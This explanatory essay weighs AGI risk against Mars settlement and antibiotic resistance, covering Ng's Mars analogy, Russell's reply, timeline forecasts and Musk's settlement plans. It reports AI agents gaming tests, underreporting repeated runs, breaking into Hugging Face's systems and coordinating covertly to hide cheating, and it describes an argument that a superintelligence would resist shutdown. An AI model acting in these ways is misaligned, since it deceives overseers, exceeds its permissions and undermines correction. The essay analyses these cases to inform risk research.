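# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Major Future Problem? Comparisons with Mars Settlement, Antibiotic Resistance and Other Global Risks

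## What it means to call artificial general intelligence a significant problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and researchers, governments and charities disagree about how much people should worry about it. In these debates, some often compare AGI to remote worries such as overpopulation on Mars, while others compare it to pandemics, nuclear war or antibiotic resistance, which is the ability of bacteria to survive the drugs meant to kill them. These comparisons are useful only if people know what they are comparing and what they mean by "important".

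### The terms

No definition of AGI is universally accepted. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether a system matches a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, so a system can excel at mathematics and still fall short because it doesn't retain what a user told it yesterday. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

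The choice of definition affects forecasts. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median for "high-level machine intelligence", though the two sound similar. New achievements don't settle whether AGI is here or decades away, because people can agree about what a model does but define AGI differently. In 2023 a research team said it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did and argued about whether it counted as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites speculation, including from Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, that some current models already reach a kind of AGI.

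Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, defining it as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. Many of the gravest warnings are about superintelligence, and they apply to AGI only if human-level systems speed up AI research and help build their own successors. Genewein and colleagues treat this process as one of four possible routes to superintelligence and note that it could also taper off.

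Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives a small example. Developers trained a program to collect points in a computer race, expecting it to learn to win. Instead, it learned to circle around collecting points and never finished the race. Misuse means that the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm. In *Artificial general intelligence*, a family doctor's warning about public health, Armitage (2025) gives an example of each. Terrorists might misuse AGI to cripple hospital computers, while a misaligned system told to control infectious disease might lock everyone in quarantine.

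Forecasters who compare AI with other dangers define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a population of 8 billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. COVID-19 was far below this threshold. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts its toll at probably over 20 million, or about a quarter of one per cent of the world's population.

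An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. The same guide gives the example of two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, and one that kills everyone. Both are global catastrophes, but only the second is existential.

A catastrophe could also be existential without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a slow transfer of decisions to AI systems that leaves people alive, perhaps even prosperous, but with no realistic way to take back control. Whether this would be an existential catastrophe is open to some dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) assumes that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be one, but allows that people could question this. The philosopher Toby Ord's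 definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential complicates the question, because he would count new kinds of moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity".

### A harm, a project and a technology

Antibiotic resistance, the settlement of other planets and AGI are awkward to rank because they are different kinds of thing.

Antibiotic resistance already kills people, and researchers can estimate how many. It has no benefits to weigh against those deaths. The remaining questions are how much of it doctors and governments can prevent, and what that would cost.

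Settling other planets is a project, so people judge it by what it would achieve, how likely it is to work and what else the money could buy.

Unlike antibiotic resistance, AGI is a technology that companies want to build for its benefits, which could be very large, and the possible harms come from the same systems. 80,000 Hours ranks the risks of advanced AI at the top of its list of world problems, yet it also expects that an AI boom would bring much cheaper green energy, new treatments for disease and expert advice for pennies. Slowing AGI down would therefore delay these benefits, and some patients would wait longer for a cure.

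The question "Is AGI a bigger problem than antibiotic resistance?" therefore compares a technology with a harm. It makes more sense to compare resistance with the harms AGI might cause, and to consider AGI's benefits when someone proposes a remedy that would sacrifice some of them.

The harms of AGI are mostly in the future, but AI in general is already causing harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes criminals using today's systems for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. It separates these documented harms from others that remain uncertain and could be severe. People who argue about AGI are usually concerned with the second group.

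### Five yardsticks

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. These criteria work well for a disease with a known toll, but assessing a harm that has not happened yet also requires estimating how likely it is and when it would come.

**Scale** is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. The physicist David MacKay estimated that Britain would save at most 0.01% of its energy if everyone followed the advice to unplug idle phone chargers. Home insulation saves roughly a thousand times as much. Intuition is a poor guide to scale. In one well-known study, people offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000.

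**Probability** is the chance that the harm happens. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though their houses will probably not burn down this year. Governments also prepare for harms that may not happen. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

**Timing** is when the harm would arrive and how long people have to prepare. AI has several relevant dates, because a capability can exist in a laboratory well before companies deploy it, and companies can deploy it well before economists can measure any effect on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised their productivity. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users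 within two months. Timing also depends on the type of harm. A system that can help design a weapon is dangerous as soon as the wrong person has access to it, while mass unemployment would require wide deployment first.

**Neglectedness** is how little money and work a problem receives relative to its size. It matters because the first people to work on a problem take the cheapest opportunities. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved lives for about $300 each in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. As a rule of thumb, if two problems are the same size and one already has ten times the resources, an extra person working on that one will achieve about a tenth as much.

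**Tractability** is the share of a problem that an extra unit of money or work would solve. Scared Straight, an American programme, showed young offenders life in jail to frighten them out of crime. Youth crime was a real problem and the programme spread to more than 30 states, but it probably caused more crime. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each dollar spent on it did over $200 of damage.

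### Expected loss

Scale and probability combine into a single number, the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a hypothetical country faces two dangers over the next ten years. A polluted river is certain to kill 1,000 people. A dam will probably hold, but if it bursts, it will kill a million. Two engineers inspect the dam and disagree about how likely it is to burst.

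| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted river | certain (1) | 1,000 | 1,000 deaths |
| Dam, first engineer | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 deaths |
| Dam, second engineer | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 deaths |

If the first engineer is right, the rare disaster and the certain one have the same expected harm. Most claims that AGI belongs beside problems that kill people today rely on the same reasoning, that an improbable harm can be as bad in expectation as a certain one if it is big enough.

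The figure of 1,000 deaths is an average over many imaginary dams, while the actual dam will cause either no deaths or a million. Engineers can at least check the figure against real dams that have burst, but there is no record of earlier AGIs, so the probability comes from argument and judgement, and a tenfold disagreement about it is enough to change the ranking. The periods must also match, because comparing a chance per century with deaths per year gives nonsense.

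The size of a problem can also depend on whether future generations count morally. Of the two nuclear wars described earlier, the one that kills 100% of people is about 1% worse than the one that kills 99% if only people now alive count, but far worse if future generations count, because it also prevents all of them from existing. Someone who counts future generations can multiply even a tiny chance of extinction by an enormous loss, and extinction then outweighs everything else on the list. Someone who uses the same probability but counts only the living gets a far smaller expected loss.

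Expected loss also leaves out how much good money can do. The river and the dam have the same expected loss, but suppose $10 million spent on the river would prevent 5% of the deaths there, saving 50 lives. The same sum spent on the dam would lower the first engineer's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 0.9 in 1,000, saving 100 lives in expectation. But if nobody knows which part of the dam is weak, the repairs may do nothing, and then the money would save more lives at the river.

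This is one reason why the yardsticks can give different results. Another is that a problem can score well on one yardstick for the same reason it scores badly on another. A harm that is certain, visible and happening now scores well on probability and timing, but it tends to attract money and so scores worse on neglectedness, although many diseases of the poor are both certain and neglected. A distant harm may have hardly anyone working on it, which should make the first efforts more cost-effective, but it is hard to test a remedy for something that has not happened. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

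80,000 Hours treats scale, neglectedness and solvability as factors that roughly multiply, so a very high score on one can make up for a low score on another, but not for a zero. Trying to reduce a danger that no one can do anything about is therefore a poor use of money, even if the danger is huge, likely and neglected.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who call AGI a significant problem are often claiming that AGI is likely, that it is dangerous, and that working on the problem now is worth the money and effort. Each claim needs its own evidence.

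It is possible to consider AGI dangerous without expecting it soon or making it a top policy priority. A Brookings commentary accepts that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what its developers mean, and says building one before that changes would be extremely risky. But it considers such systems remote, so it recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent AI harms while research on misalignment continues.

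The position is coherent, but its evidence on timing is out of date. In July 2025 the commentary could describe AI agents as glitchy and nowhere near the level of an ordinary research technician. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems have done since, including proving the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results don't prove that AGI is close under every definition, but anyone who calls the danger remote now needs more recent evidence.

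AGI could also be likely but fairly harmless. Genewein and colleagues accept that it may turn out to be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet or the smartphone. Or a person could think AGI is unlikely this decade and still want to pay for preparation, for the same reason as the Taiwan planners.

"Dangerous" can also refer to several different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction. People live in many places and adapt, so anyone arguing that AGI would cause extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail. Someone arguing that it would cause a global catastrophe doesn't have to explain most of that. Someone arguing that people would permanently lose control has to explain why they could never regain it.

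Whether the work is worth its cost depends on the other two claims, on tractability, and on what the funder cares about. Sarma and colleagues point out, about forecasts in general, that two people can accept the same forecast and reasonably choose differently because they have different aims, budgets and tolerance for risk. A health minister and a charity that gives weight to people not yet born could agree on every probability and still fund different things. The minister might choose antibiotic resistance because patients are dying of resistant infections this year.

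## Andrew Ng's Mars comparison: is the danger too distant to work on?

The best-known comparison between AI and a distant worry comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who taught at Stanford and co-founded the online education company Coursera. In 2015 he was running AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu (Harris, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, 2015). That March he gave a keynote about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and tried to separate hype from reality. insideHPC (2015) mentioned "evil killer robots" as an example of the hype.

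Ng first compared killer robots to overpopulation on Mars the same year. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes him as saying that killer robots might exist in the far future, but that he doesn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't worry about too many people on Mars. The online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI") includes a longer version, in which Ng imagines a Mars colony hundreds of years from now where people are dying of pollution. He accepts that this would be an urgent problem then, but says "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He says AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that".

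He repeated the comparison on 9 March 2016 at Structure Data, a technology conference in San Francisco. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes the short version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng didn't object to others setting up committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one. He was more worried about jobs, which he expected AI to start replacing within a couple of years, and he suggested paying displaced workers to study. A year later he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs.

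The argument has two premises: that AI won't be dangerous for a very long time, perhaps centuries, and that nobody can do anything useful about the danger yet. The second matters more, because even a distant danger may deserve some work if useful work is possible now, and the date hardly matters if it isn't.

### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argues that the right time to start work on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. If engineers thought they needed 20 to 50 years to learn how to deflect it, the latest safe starting date would fall between 2019 and 2049,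 and since they wouldn't know exactly when, they should start in 2019. TIME retells another of Russell's examples, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply.

Russell's own timeline for AGI was about eighty years, which he considered more conservative than the typical AI researcher's, according to *Russell's Human Compatible*, Overcoming Bias' review of his book. But he also thought superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly if it needed only one more conceptual breakthrough.

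Overpopulation on Mars could not arrive suddenly. A colony of 1,000 people growing by 2% a year would take about 700 years to reach a billion, and the settlers would see the problem coming in each census. Someone who expects that much warning can reasonably put the problem off.

Russell also calls the analogy false because nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars. Existing plans to settle the planet are far smaller, while companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

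The two Mars stories differ in whether people can fix the problem after they arrive. Settlers can deal with crowding as it develops, but they need air on the first day. Controlling AGI is more like crowding if developers could correct a misaligned system once it was running, and more like air if they couldn't. Russell thinks they might not be able to, because a superintelligent system would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. If he is wrong, much of the work on controlling AGI can wait.

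Ng also linked the danger to sentience, and said he saw no clear path by which AI could become sentient. Russell's worry doesn't require sentience, just as a chess program can win without having feelings about its opponent. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes him as saying the concern is machines that make high-quality decisions in pursuit of aims that don't quite match human values.

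The asteroid example is a weak comparison, though, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and estimate its mass decades ahead, so engineers know roughly what they have to move. In 2015 nobody knew how an AGI would work. An engineer in 1880 who worried about the safety of jet airliners would have been right that it would matter one day, but could have done very little about it. Early warnings can be correct, as Alexander Fleming's was about antibiotic resistance when penicillin was still new, but people can foresee a danger correctly before they know how to work on it. Russell's reply shows that distance alone is a poor reason to wait, but it doesn't settle whether there was useful work to do.

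### How far away is AGI?

Most current forecasts put AGI years or decades away. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

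LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90% of their peers. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work. The panel forecast whether more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

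The median expert gave that an 80% probability. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they overstate how soon the experts expect it. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
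|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

That leaves about a one in five chance that Ng's "hundreds of years" is right, or that AGI never comes.

The panel's dates may be too late. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. The experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 also raised their average forecast of AI's technological importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

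The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The update defines this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

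Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good at one kind of work, and it could exist inside a single company without being for sale. LEAP's AGI has to do nearly every office job at a reasonable price, and most of a panel of experts has to agree that it qualifies. A person could expect the AI researcher in 2027 and LEAP's AGI in the 2030s without contradicting themselves.

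But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Such AI would be at least as capable as LEAP's AGI, yet the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

They also looked at different evidence. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, and Lifland and colleagues relied most on a METR study of Anthropic that came out in November. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR combined the results of many tests into a single score and estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed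 that about 80% of the current extra speed came from AI helping with the research.

Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

If AI speeds up AI research, the next AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. This feedback makes their forecast dates earlier, but the dates are early even without it. Extending the recent pace in a straight line puts the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Adding the feedback to their main model gives a median of February 2027.

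The forecast relies heavily on one company and one estimate. METR's calculation gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and METR itself calls the 80% a guess. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

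Their forecasts have also changed considerably. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, moved his date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than his colleagues did, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, all of them expected it in 2027. They have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

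### A direct test of automated research

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can already do an AI researcher's work on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips. Epoch asked them to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published a method for this, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen that paper or had internet access, so Epoch could compare their inventions with the human one.

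Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted them.

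Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not fully match the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with research ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

Epoch and METR could both be right. METR estimated how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, while Epoch tested AI working alone. AI can make human researchers much faster long before it can replace them, and the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI going from speeding up researchers to replacing them within about a year. Epoch's result is a modest reason to be cautious about that forecast. Epoch tested the models on only one research problem, their makers have since replaced them, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast.

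Ordinary office work gives similar grounds for caution. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. This performance falls far short of LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every office job.

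Some people still defend a version of Ng's claim about timing. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that superintelligence may be impossible and is in any case many key innovations away. He thinks that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, and he dismisses self-improving AI as an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. Newport may be right that important ideas are missing, but the age of an idea is no evidence against it, and researchers now measure how much AI contributes to AI research, which they didn't in the 1960s.

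Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" could be right, but it is a poor basis for planning, since a panel that includes many cautious people gives AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. That forecast is for AGI, not killer robots, and the panel forecast catastrophe separately.

### Can anyone do useful work now?

Ng had a point when he said he didn't know how to work on the problem. The AI that companies were using in 2016 recognised faces in photographs, understood speech and filtered spam. A spam filter doesn't make plans, so researchers can learn little from it about how an AI's plans go wrong. One commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, who had looked into the issue, still thought Ng's remark was accurate in the ordinary sense of "productive".

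Researchers can now observe misalignment in working systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave it a set of software tasks and counted how often it cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. Researchers can vary this wording and measure the effect.

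*Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, describes a larger case from July 2026, a test in which OpenAI asked AI agents to break into software and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but around 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work. About 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most already had the right answers and were looking for how the test was graded so that they could hide their cheating.

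OpenAI traced the behaviour to training that rewarded cheating, tasks the agents couldn't finish, and agents picking up goals from each other. Each cause suggests something to fix. OpenAI also found that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have flagged the break-in more than a day ahead, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. This is the sort of productive work that Ng couldn't see in 2015.

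Today's safety work may not be enough for superintelligence. Monitoring an agent's reasoning helps only as long as the reasoning is honest and people can follow it, and a much more capable system might learn to hide its intentions. Nobody can test a remedy on a system that doesn't exist, but researchers can learn from current systems, as engineers designing a new aircraft learn from the crashes of older ones. The claim that there is nothing useful to do no longer holds for misalignment in general, though it is still unclear how much of today's work will carry over.

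### From too distant to too unlikely

Ng's argument has changed since 2016. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following week, Ng wrote in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He respected several of the signatories, though, and promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed with him.

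By December he had a number. Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, broke an AI takeover into steps and estimated the probability of each over the next 100 years. He gave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to notice it or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it gains the means to kill everyone:

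1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

With 8 billion people alive, that probability implies an expected 800 deaths over a century, counting only people now living, which would make extinction from AI a very small problem. But if each of the three estimates is ten times too low, the probability rises to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to 800,000 deaths. Ng calls the calculation an illustration with debatable assumptions, although he does believe the risk is vanishingly small.

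Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. An AI capable of planning to kill everyone would probably also be good at concealing the plan, so the chance that other systems miss it could be well above 1 in 100. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction, while the total risk is the sum over all routes.

The Hugging Face break-in also weakens one of Ng's reasons for giving the opening step a low figure, which is that AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. According to The Batch, the agents recognised that the break-in was out of bounds and unethical but carried on. Breaking into a company's servers to pass a test is very far from planning to wipe out humanity, though, so Ng's figure could still be right.

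Ng's Senate statement also contradicts his earlier Mars argument. He asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out how AI catastrophes might happen and how likely each one is. He would have no reason to ask for this if he thought it was too early for useful work.

Ng has not become more worried. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that he also said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Companies may well have such motives, but those motives don't explain a warning from someone who has just quit, and a self-interested warning can still be correct.

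After the July break-in, Ng's newsletter recommended training agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules, monitoring them, and isolating them properly during tests. It called for better engineering "rather than a pause in AI development". Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they don't think companies are on track to align an AI that can do all the companies' research by the time they build one.

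## Settling Mars as insurance against extinction

Ng mentioned Mars as an example of a place too remote to worry about. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, wants people to settle it to protect humanity. While everyone lives on one planet, a single disaster could kill everyone. A city on Mars could keep humanity alive even if everybody on Earth died. According to Particle.news' *Elon Musk Declares Mars Colonization Humanity's 'Life Insurance'*, Musk thinks this insurance works only if the city could survive without supplies from Earth.

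SpaceX made the same argument to investors when it sold shares to the public in 2026. It aims for "species-level redundancy" through a self-sustaining colony of at least a million people (*SpaceX outlines plan for self-sustaining civilization on Mars*, The Independent, 2026). SpaceX also argued in its prospectus that living on one planet carries "existential risk with a probability of one" (*The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026), and said it didn't want humans to share the fate of the dinosaurs.

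That probability is right only over a very long period. Musk points out that the Sun will eventually expand and destroy Earth, but that is about five billion years away. Someone deciding what to fund today needs to know the chance of extinction over the next century or so, which is much more disputed.

Musk also thinks extinction would be an unusually large loss, because there may be no other intelligent life. In a 2023 post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he wrote that humans "are the only tiny candle of consciousness in an abyss of darkness".

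### Musk's dates for AI and for Mars

Musk named uncontrolled AI as a threat to humanity, along with natural disasters and world war, in an interview with the American magazine Tablet, according to Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026). In July he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that the risk from AI and robots was "not zero". When the interviewer asked whether he still gave a 10–20% chance that killer robots would end humanity, he talked about the eventual death of the universe instead.

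In the same interview he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten.

SpaceX now plans to build on the Moon first. Musk said in February 2026 that the company could build a "self-growing city" there in under ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) reported. By July he sounded more hopeful. According to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, he wanted to send the first cargo to both the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026, land people on both within five years, and have thousands of people on Mars in 10 to 12 years.

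| Event | Musk's 2026 estimate |
|---|---|
| AI exceeds all human intelligence combined | about 2031 |
| People reach Mars | by 2031 |
| City on the Moon | by 2036 |
| Humans probably no longer in control of AI | 2036 |
| Thousands of people on Mars | 2036 to 2038 |
| Self-growing city on Mars | after 2046 |

The two sets of Mars dates can both be right, because a few thousand people living on supplies from Earth are not yet a self-growing city and are far short of a million. If 5,000 people lived on Mars in 2038 and their number doubled every five years, they would reach a million in about 2076.

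Others expect settling Mars to take longer, if it happens at all. Fortune (2026) gives a range from several decades to never, and cites the astrophysicist Paul Sutter's complaint that Musk's timeline doesn't correspond to a real plan. SpaceX warned investors that its Moon and Mars ventures "may ultimately be unsuccessful", according to The Spectator.

### How much the insurance is worth

The value of the insurance is the chance that it saves humanity:

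value = S × (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …)

S is the chance that the settlement is self-sufficient before disaster strikes. For each hazard, p is the chance that it would kill everyone on Earth, and e is the chance that the settlement escapes it. A nuclear war that leaves survivors on Earth doesn't count towards p, because humanity would survive that without Mars.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. They cover a century, and at first we assume that a hostile superintelligence and a nuclear war are equally likely to spread from Earth to Mars.

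| Hazard | Chance it would kill everyone on Earth (p) | Chance the settlement escapes (e) | p × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | 1 in a million | 90% | 0.9 in a million |
| Pandemic | 1,000 in a million | 80% | 800 in a million |
| Nuclear war | 100 in a million | 90% | 90 in a million |
| Hostile superintelligence | 10,000 in a million | 90% | 9,000 in a million |

The last column adds up to about 9,891 in a million. If the settlement has a 10% chance of being self-sufficient in time, its chance of saving humanity is about 989 in a million, or roughly 1 in 1,000.

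Asteroids, SpaceX's own example, add almost nothing to the value of the insurance. The one that killed the dinosaurs hit 66 million years ago, and such impacts are so rare that even perfect protection would add little safety in any one century. Astronomers can also look for large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. Nearly all of the insurance's value in this example comes from protection against AI, so it depends on whether a settlement could escape a hostile superintelligence.

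### Could AI follow people to Mars?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reportedly raised this problem with Musk in 2012, in an exchange that the New York Times described in 2023 and Gizmodo retells. Musk said a Mars colony would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers and wipe them out. Musk was apparently speechless. He later invested in DeepMind, partly to learn more about the technology, according to Business Insider. Hassabis was looking for investors at the time, but that has no bearing on whether his objection is sound.

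A Mars settlement might not protect humanity from a superintelligence on Earth, because the two planets would be connected by radio, with signals taking about 3 to 22 minutes to cross. Similarly, a company's backup files in another city would survive an office fire, but a computer virus could destroy them if the two sites were connected. A superintelligence could send instructions to Mars or a copy of itself, which would not need air or food.

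Settlers would probably bring AI with them anyway. In the 2026 interview *Elon Musk*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why a dangerous AI wouldn't follow people to Mars when Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI, would be on the same ship. SpaceX had by then agreed to combine with xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the acquisition to 2 February 2026, so one company would supply both the refuge and the AI on board.

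Suppose Hassabis's objection lowers the settlement's estimated chance of escaping a hostile superintelligence from 90% to 5%. The AI row then contributes 500 in a million instead of 9,000, and the value of the insurance falls from 989 to 139 in a million.

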